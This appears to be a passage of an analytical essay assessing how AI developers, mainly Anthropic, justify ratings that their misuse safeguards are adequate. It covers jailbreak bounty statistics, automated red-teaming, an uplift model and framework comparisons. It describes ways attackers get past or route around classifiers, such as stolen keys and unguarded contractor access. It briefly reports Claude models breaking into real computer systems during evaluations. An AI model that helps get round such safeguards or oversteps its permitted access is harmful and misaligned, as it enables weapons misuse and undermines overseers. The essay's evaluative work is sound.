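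The finished safety case's main claim is that the model does not raise the risk above T. Three claims support it: the model adds serious risk only by helping novices follow the route that the developer studied, the safeguards and the response plan keep that risk below T, and the safeguards will stay in place. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion can look for the supporting claim that fails.

Many branches of the argument end in "expert assessment". This is the only evidence listed for the claims that the test requests resemble real ones and that the uplift model's assumptions and numbers are conservative. The red team carefully measures one input, but experts estimate most of the others.

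Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. One is that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Real attackers could skip a question that the classifier blocks and look up the answer elsewhere. Another is that attempts are independent, although attackers can copy each other's jailbreaks. A developer can allow for such problems by choosing pessimistic numbers, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much pessimism would cause false alarms.

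### Anthropic's argument from obstacles

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) does not estimate expected harm. The company wrote that nobody could base such an estimate on real-world statistics. Its own standard requires safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic took this to mean that it must identify the most likely ways AI could help someone build a weapon and put "significant obstacles" in the way. It acknowledged that others might interpret the standard more strictly.

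Anthropic is right that the numbers in an uplift model would be guesses. But a developer that calls an obstacle significant is also guessing how patient attackers are, and readers can't see that guess. An uplift model would at least let readers replace the developer's number with their own.

Anthropic's main evidence from human testers was a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. It estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50, and presented this as the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak.

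HackerOne, whose platform hosts Anthropic's bounty programme, reports in its case study *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the challenge had 339 participants. Only one of the four winning teams used a universal jailbreak, the kind that worries Anthropic most. Another used a borderline one, and two used several separate jailbreaks. The 50-hour average is therefore the time it took to get eight answers by any means, not specifically with a universal jailbreak.

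The answers that testers extracted also contained less of the detail graders were looking for, about 69% as much as an unguarded model's answers across the eight questions. Anthropic pointed out that some of this gap arose because testers moved on as soon as an answer passed. On one question, the extracted answers scored higher than the unguarded model's.

If a jailbreak makes a model less accurate, the loss matters more in a long project than in a short one. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will get all the steps of a 30-step project right about 21% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its accuracy to 90%, that falls to about 4%. Attackers can check some answers and ask again, so the real effect would be smaller, but it can still make the jailbreak much less useful for a project that takes several months.

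Automated tests gave better results. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The version that Anthropic tested shortly before release blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that outside testers had used successfully against an early system. A previous version, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, blocked 93.1% of them. These tests used known attacks, so they are better evidence that Anthropic had learned from its testers than of how the classifiers would handle new attacks.

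Anthropic split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The success rate of the attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took less than an hour and evaluating it took up to two more hours, although deployment could add days. On one set of advanced science questions, the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

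The red-teaming evidence came from earlier classifiers than the ones that protected Claude Opus 4. Anthropic warned that the released classifiers might be weaker because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests.

### One day in five to ten

Anthropic came closest to giving a number for the whole system when it forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would "generally be available for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". It reasoned that such jailbreaks are hard to find, few people have a motive to look for them, and it would notice and fix them quickly, but it did not publish a calculation.

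The share of days on which a public jailbreak is available depends on how often jailbreaks become public and how long they last. Four a year, lasting ten days each, would make one available about one day in nine. A single jailbreak lasting 60 days would be available about one day in six. One flaw could therefore use up the whole allowance if it took long enough to fix. Anthropic expected to make ordinary fixes in one to ten days, but said that flaws requiring new kinds of defence could take weeks or months.

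Suppose an attacker needs the model's help on 30 separate days. If a jailbreak works one day in five and those days are evenly spread, the project takes 150 calendar days. If it works one day in ten, the project takes 300. Such delays could make some attackers give up and would give the company and the police more time to notice the rest.

The same rates offer much less protection if the available days are consecutive. Over a year, one day in ten is about 37 days and one day in five is 73. If those days form a single block, an attacker who starts when it opens finishes in 30 days. Someone who starts on a random day has a 10% to 20% chance of finishing within 60 days, compared with no chance if the days were evenly spread. Blocks are also more realistic, because a jailbreak normally keeps working until somebody fixes it. People who hear about a public jailbreak can start then, rather than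 on a random day.

The longest period during which safeguards fail therefore matters more than the share of days on which they fail. An attacker who needs 30 consecutive days of access will fail if every jailbreak lasts less than a week, however many there are. An attacker who can stop and resume is harder to block, and could also use a day when a jailbreak works to ask questions in advance. That would work for planning, but less well for problems that only come up in the laboratory.

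Anthropic expected to notice if jailbreaks turned out to be available "far more frequently" than it had forecast, and to consider costly remedies, but it did not treat the forecast as a pass mark. The Responsible Scaling Officer had to investigate any change that could materially weaken the argument, and to act within 30 days. That deadline is close to the one-month limit in the example safety case, but Anthropic published no simulation showing that a month was short enough.

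### The evidence after release

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it knew of no public universal jailbreak since May 2025. This was better than its forecast, which had allowed for one to be available on 18 to 36 days in any half-year. The report is fairly good evidence that there were none, because Anthropic counts a jailbreak as public if an ordinary internet search can readily find it, and the company should usually be able to find such a jailbreak too.

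Anthropic has much less evidence about jailbreaks that people keep to themselves. Its contractors searched private forums and black markets and found no universal jailbreaks, but the company conceded that it couldn't tell whether there were none or the contractors had failed to get into the right places.

Repairs took longer than Anthropic had hoped, which is worrying even though all the jailbreaks in question were private and so did not count against the forecast. Any of them could have become public if a tester had leaked it or an attacker had found it independently, and it would then have remained available until it was fixed. Anthropic did not say how long repairs took, but if four jailbreaks a year leaked and each took three weeks to fix, one would be available on 23% of days, which is above the top of Anthropic's range.

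Government testers made some of the most serious findings. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how American and British government testers found a sophisticated universal jailbreak, and how the company made deeper changes in response rather than fixing only that attack. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) concluded from the August report that UK AISI was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods, and doubted that even UK AISI was close to the limit of what is possible.

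According to The Next Web, the higher estimate of biological and chemical risk in that report came from a gap in the classifiers' coverage, so it provides little evidence of how well the classifiers work when they are running.

### Automated red-teaming

In February, Anthropic also set a goal of outperforming all its bounty participants combined at finding jailbreaks. It had "moderate confidence" that it would do this by January 2027, and did so in October 2026. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) compares an automated system with the bounties the company ran on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September. The system and the bounty participants attacked three generations of classifiers with the same eight questions, making 24 question-classifier pairs. The system beat the best human entry in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took one to two days, while the bounties ran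 for weeks or months.

This should help Anthropic find weaknesses before release and check its fixes the same day. The 24 results are not fully independent, because the same eight questions appear three times and the classifiers are presumably related. Anthropic also did not explain in its announcement what it counted as a better jailbreak, or whether its system had more access to the classifiers than an outsider would, though it promised a longer account.

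The result also weakens the evidence from the bounty, which until October was one of Anthropic's main reasons for thinking that jailbreaks were rare and hard to find. The company has now shown that an automated system could do better than the best participant within two days, on the same questions and against the same classifiers. The bounty had therefore revealed less about the classifiers' weaknesses than it seemed to.

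Attackers may build systems similar to Anthropic's. The 33 to 50 hours in the public challenge were human work, and an attacker with capable AI agents might need only a few hours of their own time. In the uplift model, this would shrink E(r), the delay that safeguards impose, even if the safeguards stayed the same. The delay won't necessarily disappear, because an attacker may not be able to match Anthropic's system and a company can ban accounts that send thousands of suspicious requests. But a developer that measured the delay with human testers in 2025 should measure it again. Anthropic acknowledges in its safety roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

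### What counts as a jailbreak

Whether a developer can claim that a model has no known universal jailbreaks also depends on who decides what counts as one. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that internal and external tests had found no universal jailbreak. CyberScoop noted that the company did not say whether the tests had found partial ones. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have broken the safeguards shortly after the launch, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

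Anthropic may well have been right, since people who announce jailbreaks often have only a few rude or mildly improper answers to show. But outsiders had no shared definition to apply. Anthropic itself wrote that there was "no agreed-upon framework" for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and proposed one for discussion. It had also admitted in its 2025 report that it was often unclear whether a jailbreak that slightly degraded the model still counted as highly effective. The forecast of one day in five to ten applied only to highly effective jailbreaks, so the company could meet it partly by judging borderline cases in its own favor.

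### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's and Google's frameworks lead to the same problem because neither includes a published pass mark for safeguards. OpenAI's High threshold in biology also concerns novices, so OpenAI's safeguards have to stop much the same attackers as Anthropic's.

The companies differ more in the kinds of evidence they accept. OpenAI allows an argument that monitors will catch malicious users before they do too much harm. In 2025 Anthropic planned to use slower, more powerful classifiers to look for jailbreaks after the fact, but by February 2026 it had "de-emphasized" this because the results had not been actionable enough. Developers testing a safeguard that catches malicious users have to measure how many it identifies and how quickly it acts. The time needed to find a jailbreak matters less for this kind of safeguard than for one that blocks answers.

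Monitoring can work even if it misses most dangerous exchanges. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each one, it has a 99.5% chance of catching someone who needs 50 of them. Like the classifiers, monitoring protects much better against a long project than against a short one.

Google requires a safety case at its higher grade of threshold. The tree of claims by Clymer and colleagues shows what one could look like. If Google published a similar tree, outsiders could tell whether its argument depends on blocking attackers, catching them or something else.

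Testers can break every company's safeguards. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher reports that their team tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and Anthropic's classifiers, found attacks on both companies' systems, and helped fix them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence, describes the effectiveness of current protections as often uncertain and as varying over time and between uses.

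### Whether attackers need prolonged help

Anthropic's case and the example safety case both assume that a novice needs help for weeks or months. Anthropic reached this view after consulting biosecurity experts, and it fits what most people know about laboratory work, where things go wrong in unexpected ways.

In Anthropic's two-day bioweapons planning trial, Claude Opus 4 more than doubled participants' scores. If a jailbreak were available one day in every five to ten, an attacker could get two days of help within 10 to 20 days, even if the available days were evenly spread. Every plan in the trial still contained critical errors, which supports Anthropic's view that two days of help are not enough. But the model helped a good deal in a short time, which fits that view less well, and a stronger model might leave fewer errors to fix.

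thezvi raises a different objection. An attacker may already have most of the skills and be stuck on one problem, in which case a single conversation could be enough. The assumption of prolonged help is most plausible for a complete beginner, and becomes less plausible as the attacker's own knowledge grows. A trained biologist would need the model less often, and would also be better at spotting its mistakes.

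Anthropic's classifiers are also meant to block harmful short conversations, so the safeguards would still be of some use if the assumption is wrong. But the company's priorities, including its focus on universal jailbreaks, depend on that assumption. Clymer and colleagues say their kind of safety case is hard to make when a small number of requests can enable significant harm.

### Whether testers resemble attackers

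In some ways, testers have an easier task than attackers. In Anthropic's public challenge, testers got feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was good enough. On the sixth question, the successful testers needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. A novice trying to make a weapon has no such grader, and may not realise that a confident answer is wrong. Bounty participants also use accounts that Anthropic provides for testing, and don't risk a police investigation.

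In other ways, real attackers have an advantage over bounty participants. Participants work on eight fixed questions and have to sign a confidentiality agreement, which some talented hackers will refuse to do. Attackers can choose their own questions, use stolen accounts and keep trying for as long as they like. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which groups that the company tracks misused its models. These groups have little in common with the lone novice in the safety case, and the report warns that AI lets hackers operate faster and across more targets with fewer resources.

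When people can share jailbreaks, developers also need to compare their testers with the best jailbreaker who is willing to share, rather than comparing the average tester with the average attacker. If only one of 1,000 novices can find a jailbreak, the other 999 can still use it once that person posts it online. The person who posts it may have no interest in weapons.

Bounties are partly an attempt to reach that person first. In May 2025, Anthropic paid up to $26,000, less than a novice in the example safety case could spend. By February 2026, the maximum was $45,000, so a single novice could no longer outbid the company. A seller could still earn more by selling to ten buyers at $10,000 each. Anthropic argues that it would probably learn of a jailbreak with many buyers, since any of them could report it and claim the bounty. That is reasonable, though the argument is weaker for buyers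 who want a weapon rather than money.

### What a failed search shows

When testers search for jailbreaks and find none, their result puts an upper limit on how common jailbreaks are likely to be, and the limit falls the more they search. Anthropic cites a study of an early classifier in which 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 100 people each searching for ten hours a month would spend 12,000 hours a year and find about 12 universal jailbreaks.

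In the later public challenge, one team found a universal jailbreak, which shows that this concern is more than theoretical. The challenge tested a different classifier and different questions, so the results aren't directly comparable.

Developers could learn more by comparing what separate teams find. If bounty participants and a government team each find ten jailbreaks, and five appear on both lists, then each team has found half of the other's jailbreaks. This suggests that each has found about half of all the jailbreaks, so there are about 20 in total and about five remain unknown. If only one jailbreak appears on both lists, the estimated total is about 100, with about 81 still unknown. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

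This method would probably underestimate the number of jailbreaks, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. Anthropic reports that many of the jailbreaks it knows about exploit overlapping weaknesses, so one fix may block several, including some that nobody has found. Counting weaknesses would therefore be more useful than counting jailbreaks, and a long list of new jailbreaks doesn't necessarily mean that the safeguards are getting worse.

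## Whether safeguards cover every route to the model, and for how long

Red-teaming measures how well a classifier resists attack when it is running. Someone who can reach the model without passing through a classifier doesn't need a jailbreak. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that tens of thousands of people had such access for eleven months, and it raised its February estimate of the risk from existing chemical and biological weapons.

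### Eleven months without classifiers

Contractors hired through outside vendors talk to Anthropic's models and judge the answers on what the company calls its human feedback platforms. Anthropic released its first models with ASL-3 classifiers in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from these platforms, according to The Next Web.

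About 50,000 people had access during that time, and they generated about 133 million exchanges, an average of roughly 2,700 each. Some only rated a fixed set of answers, but the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these people. Anthropic later wrote that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its label for the threat from existing chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic thought such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

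The cause was a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the conversations never reached the systems that look for misuse. One flag therefore disabled two layers that are supposed to be separate, since later review is meant to catch some of what gets past the classifiers.

The raw transcripts still existed, and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent in the affected period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. The remaining 62 had no obvious explanation.

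Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have helped with either legitimate research or work on a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

Anthropic nevertheless raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". It wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". That worry probably also explains why the rating did not return to "very low" once the classifiers were running. Thezvi notes that Anthropic still considered the risk low but not negligible in August.

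### How much the search could show

The search is decent evidence that no contractor spent weeks openly asking for help with a weapon, but weaker evidence about anyone who was careful. Sonnet 5 searched what people wrote, and someone who disguises a dangerous project as ordinary research may write nothing alarming. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says some attackers know how to do this.

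The red-teaming transcripts are a bigger weakness. Anthropic thought a red-teaming job was a likely way for an attacker to gain access, and the job would also hide an attacker well, because red-teamers ask for dangerous information as part of their work. Yet staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts. If ten of them had been real attempts to get help, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. Reading the other 348 would have taken little work compared with searching 133 million exchanges.

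### The premise that failed

The false premise was that the classifiers covered every platform. The gap in coverage did not change the evidence on how strong the classifiers were, but even if Anthropic had doubled its bounty and halved the success rate of jailbreaks, the uncovered platforms would have been no safer.

The February rating was also wrong from the start, because the classifiers had never covered every route to the models, even when the first ASL-3 models came out. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its safeguards had the same flaw.

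In that report, Anthropic listed several ways to get prolonged help without a publicly known jailbreak. An attacker might develop a universal jailbreak, get a private one from someone else, abuse an exemption meant for trusted users, or steal the weights. The list did not include getting hired by a vendor. Anthropic also redacted a route from the February report, but it can't have been this one, because the company now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

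### Why the February checks missed it

Anthropic sends identical test prompts to its own service and two cloud platforms, and this check came closest to catching the gap. Sending one of those prompts from a contractor's account would have shown that nothing was blocking it, but nobody had put the contractors' platforms on the list of places to test.

The other checks would have struggled even if someone had thought of the platforms:

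- Bounty participants look for ways through a classifier, using accounts on which it is running.
- Searches of forums and black markets look for jailbreaks, and the contractors had no need of one.
- Monitoring for misuse depends on logs, which the flag had switched off.
- Vetting of exempt users applies to people to whom Anthropic has knowingly given an exemption.

thezvi thinks that if someone claims to have got past the classifiers, there is a good chance that they literally went around them. Anthropic's February evidence was mostly about going through.

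The outside review by METR (2026) did not help either, because it did not cover the part of the report on weapons.

Most of these checks start from a written list of routes, so they miss any route the list leaves out. A better check would compare the number of answers Anthropic's models produce with the number its classifiers examine, and confirm that approved exceptions account for the whole difference. The contractors' exchanges came to about 400,000 a day. That may be a small share of Anthropic's total, and internal use would hide some of it, so staff would have to break the difference down by who was using the model. That breakdown would make it hard to miss 50,000 people outside the company who were counted as internal users.

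### Contractors and Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors had used a stolen key to reach Mythos Preview, a restricted model and one of the company's most capable. The contractors worked for data-labelling vendors and had exploited a flaw to obtain the key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The route had been open for several weeks before an outsider alerted Anthropic, and it gave access to Mythos Preview without biological classifiers.

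Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. thezvi agrees that the contractors were probably not working on biological weapons, and worries more that someone was collecting the model's answers to train a copy.

In this case the failure began with access control. Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos Preview, but once the contractors had a key, there was no biological classifier in place as a second safeguard.

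Its later models have a similar arrangement. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 has broader classifiers because it is open to the public, whereas Mythos 5 is available by invitation. Giving trusted organisations a less restricted model is reasonable, but it makes a stolen key to Mythos 5 more useful to an attacker than an ordinary Fable 5 account. A statement that "the model" has adequate safeguards therefore has to be true of both versions.

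### Approved exemptions

The coverage premise requires an adequate safeguard on every route to the model, but that safeguard need not be a classifier. For some users, vetting may be adequate. Vaccine researchers ask many of the questions that classifiers are meant to block, so the model would be of little use to them without an exemption. Anthropic vets these users manually, and said in February that it expected its access controls for them to evolve.

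With up to 10,000 exemptions at one life sciences company, Anthropic probably cannot look closely at each person itself. It presumably relies largely on the customer's own hiring, much as it relied on the vendors' hiring. A life sciences company probably screens its staff better than a data-labelling vendor does, but its staff know more biology and may have access to laboratories, so a dangerous answer would be more useful to them.

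Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100,000 would misuse an unguarded model if given access to it. The chance that a group includes at least one such person is about 10% for 10,000 people and about 39% for 50,000. If the customer screens out nine in ten such people, the chance for the group of 10,000 falls to about 1%. The safety of the exemptions therefore depends mainly on the customer's screening, and the rating is only as reliable as Anthropic's knowledge of that screening.

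Exemptions still have a big advantage over the gap in the human feedback platforms because Anthropic knows about them, so it can count them, withdraw them and watch for stolen credentials. It could also publish the total number and the share that goes to organisations that do their own vetting. Neither figure would help an attacker much.

### How a rating ages

A rating that is correct when the company signs it can go out of date before the next one. Anthropic's August report, published on the 14th, covers events only up to 15 July. thezvi remarked that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

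The delay adds to the time between reports. If Anthropic waits the full six months its policy allows, the latest rating will describe the company as it was seven months earlier by the day before the next report comes out. If there is a 3% chance each month that something breaks one of the five premises, the chance over seven months is about 19%. Anthropic can include later events, as it did in the August report, which covers a mistake in the company's training data that staff discovered after 15 July.

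A new model is the most obvious thing that can invalidate a premise. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, it again called the risk from existing weapons "very low but not negligible", according to hugobowne's summary of the model's documentation, in *CB Threat Models*. The summary lists classifiers with "improved robustness" among the safeguards. So in the same month that the classifiers finally began to run on the contractors' traffic, Anthropic gave a stronger model the rating that it would later correct.

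A stronger model can also need a different kind of safeguard, so a classifier that was adequate for an older model could work as designed on a newer one and still be inadequate. In September, ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were "well below" the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The classifiers for those models were therefore aimed mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. Anthropic said it "cannot make that same assurance" for its current models, and it now restricts a wide range of biology questions on models such as Fable 5.

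Anthropic also adjusts the classifiers between reports. The Next Web reported that the company loosened the biology safeguards on one public model in 2026. There can be good reasons to do this, because dangerous biology and useful medicine overlap. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from the toxic components of snake venom. But after each change, the classifier in use differs slightly from the one tested earlier. Repairs make the safeguards stronger than their rating indicates, while a known jailbreak that staff have been slow to fix makes them weaker.

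A developer can change the threshold itself, as happened with both automated AI research and novel weapons. Anthropic revised its policy four times between the February and August reports. In February, the threshold for novel weapons was whether a model could "significantly help" fairly well-resourced groups, and Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give such groups any uplift. By August, it thought its models might give the relevant attackers significant uplift. But it had changed the threshold to whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, and it judged that its models did not meet the new threshold.

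The verdict was "not crossed" both times, although Anthropic's view of what its models can do had changed considerably. Under the February wording, the August finding would have come very close to crossing the threshold, and perhaps crossed it. thezvi considers the replacement of experts a reasonable main scenario, but worries about a threshold that covers only that scenario.

### Whether self-review worked

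On a favourable reading, Anthropic's response to the classifier gap shows that its system worked as intended. The company closed the gap, searched eleven months of traffic and published numbers that made it look careless. It then raised a rating that was already public, even though it had found no harm. thezvi had been sceptical of risk reports but decided after reading this one that the scepticism was wrong, because Anthropic had disclosed much more than it had to.

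On an unfavourable reading, a published rating was wrong for almost six months and no reader could have known. Anthropic apparently didn't know either for the first two months. It had switched the classifiers on by April, but the old rating stood until August. A short notice in April that the February rating was under review would have caused the company some embarrassment but little other harm, since the gap was already closed.

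How Anthropic finds its mistakes also matters, and in two cases it relied on outside information. A tip revealed the contractors' stolen key. Anthropic learned that Claude models had broken into real computer systems through a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of a similar incident on 21 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes Anthropic's review.

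That review found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff noticed these transcripts in August while collecting material to share with METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts with simple filters, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filters picked out, and found nothing else as serious.

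This suggests that Anthropic searches hard once it has a reason to, and that the reason often comes from somebody else. One exception is the mistake in the training data, which staff discovered themselves while looking into odd behaviour by a recent model. But the faulty filters behind it had gone unnoticed for several generations of models, so here too Anthropic found the problem only after something prompted it to look. Writing about the classifier gap, thezvi worries about how long such mistakes last and how large they get.

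Anthropic is also trying to automate some of this. It gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check whether the draft section on misalignment left anything out. In 24 minutes the model produced three criticisms, including that part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but said it had lacked time to address two of them in more detail. A model with access to the code might well find a misused flag too, if asked to check every route to the classifiers.

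Anthropic is candid about problems but slow to detect them, so the favourable and unfavourable readings are each partly right. Its candour makes future corrections more believable, but does little for someone who relies on the rating today, because the company can disclose only what it has found. The rating would be easier to rely on if Anthropic listed every route to its models, the safeguard on each, and when staff last tested it.

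Anthropic says it published its failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether those rivals have complete coverage, have found gaps and kept quiet, or haven't looked.

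## Comparing ratings across companies

Anthropic disclosed its classifier gap and its rivals disclosed nothing similar, but their coverage could easily be worse. Outsiders who want to know whether "adequate" means the same thing at two companies can compare the companies' documents, their evidence or the safeguards themselves. Documents show what each company has promised, and evidence shows how well it has supported its claims. Comparing safeguards requires attacking several companies' models in the same way and seeing which safeguards hold. A company can do well on one comparison and badly on another, for example if it has a detailed framework but a classifier that is easy to evade.

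### Scoring the documents

The most detailed comparison of documents comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% for addressing it partially, 50% for addressing it moderately and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. The paper gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

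Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and the Emirati company G42 with 24%. Meta got 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores are low partly because the criteria describe an ideal that other industries took decades to approach, so 34% does not mean that Anthropic's safeguards do a third of what they should.

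A few criteria bear directly on adequacy ratings because they assess whether a company shows that its safeguards meet its own target. No company scored above 25% for deployment safeguards. Amazon got 50% for weight security because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its controls. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got 25%, and the other eight companies got 10% or less. Stelling and colleagues concluded that none of the 12 companies had proved that either set of measures was sufficient.

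That finding applies only to the frameworks. Anthropic's ASL-3 report contains a good deal of evidence on its classifiers, but Stelling and colleagues left such reports out. They did so because companies publish very different amounts and because a framework is a lasting commitment. They assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), covers the same 12 companies but only records whether each policy contains a given element. METR found measures to limit misuse and some form of accountability in all 12 policies, security for model weights in 11, and conditions for halting development in eight. This approach shows what a policy lacks, but it can make weak policies look similar to strong ones. For example, METR counted xAI among the 11 with security for model weights, while Stelling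 and colleagues gave xAI's security measures 0% because the company said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates more than companies' frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute says it cannot verify what companies tell it. It also says it cannot assess how they protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this, so the index provides little information about half of what an adequacy rating covers.

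### How far the graders decide the scores

Stelling and colleagues reward a company for stating a clear target, whether or not the target is high. Google DeepMind got 75% for its security targets because it named RAND levels and gave reasons for them. Anthropic got less than 50%, even though its ASL-3 standard is stronger than the SL2 that Google DeepMind set for its weapons threshold. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that a company could score well with capability thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model.

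Classifying a commitment can also take judgment. The raters found that no company set a measurable pass mark for its deployment safeguards. Yet under xAI's framework at the time, a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. This could reasonably count as a pass mark for safeguards or as a limit on the model's behaviour, which falls under a different criterion.

Small differences in score therefore mean very little. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to the total, so three such changes would bring OpenAI level with Anthropic. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Z.ai has 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud has 0.87 on a scale where an A is worth 4. One grader could reverse that order by changing one grade by one letter.

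The index leaves more to its graders than SaferAI does. Graders choose how much each indicator matters, and the institute publishes only the averages, so a C could mean that everyone gave a C or that half gave an A and half an F. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published framework, yet Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D− in the framework category and DeepSeek got an F. The institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

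Two scores that agree may also share a source. The institute had its own experts grade frameworks, but it drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the G42 framework, which it ranked third.

None of these scores shows whether a safeguard is switched on. SaferAI gave Anthropic the top score during the eleven months when Anthropic's classifiers did not run on the contractors' traffic. The framework did not indicate this, and even a flawless framework would not have.

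### One capability under three frameworks

The difficulty is easier to see with a single model. Tern, the invented company, has a new model that helps novices plan how to recreate a known pathogen. In Tern's trial, novices score 20% with the tools of 2021, 25% with today's internet but no generative AI, 40% with existing public AI tools, and 50% with Tern's model without its safeguards. The table shows what three real frameworks would have required of Tern in December 2025.

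| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the model helps | People with a basic technical background | Novices with a basic relevant background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What the help achieves | Making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Creating a known threat | More expected harm, at a severe scale |
| Baseline in the threshold | None stated | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
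| Standard against misuse | Realistic attackers can't consistently get help far beyond what other tools offer | Risk "sufficiently" minimised by blocking, monitoring or restricting access | Safeguards the company "may include" |
| Standard against theft | Stop most non-state attackers | A list of practices | SL2 |
| Evidence of strength | Red-teaming | Suggested tests, none compulsory | Internal evaluation of the safeguards |

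Under OpenAI's framework, novices score 2.5 times as high with the model as with the tools of 2021, so Tern would probably have to treat the model as High. Under Google's framework, their score doubles, but Tern can't tell whether the model crosses the threshold, because a planning score doesn't measure expected harm. To estimate that harm, Tern would have to guess how many people would try to use the pathogen and how many they would kill.

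Anthropic's framework gives the oddest result. A doubling is below the ratio of 2.8 that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4, but Tern might apply ASL-3 anyway, as Anthropic did. Under the ASL-3 standard against misuse, Tern would then compare its model with other available tools, and the model is only 1.25 times as good. Tern could therefore argue that even a complete jailbreak would not "greatly" help an attacker, and that quite weak safeguards would be enough.

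If Tern rates its safeguards adequate under all three frameworks and a criminal gang then steals the weights, the rating under Anthropic's framework was wrong, because ASL-3 is supposed to stop gangs. The rating under Google's framework may still be right, because SL2 is not meant to stop them. Nobody can tell whether the rating under OpenAI's framework was right, because that framework doesn't specify which attackers the safeguards should stop.

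If novices can regularly extract a full set of instructions, but Tern's monitors catch each of them within a week and before any laboratory work, the safeguards fail Anthropic's standard but may pass OpenAI's. For Anthropic's standard, Tern would report how many hours a jailbreak takes, and for OpenAI's, the share of malicious users its monitors catch. Nobody could convert one figure into the other, even if Tern published everything.

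### Attacking several companies' models

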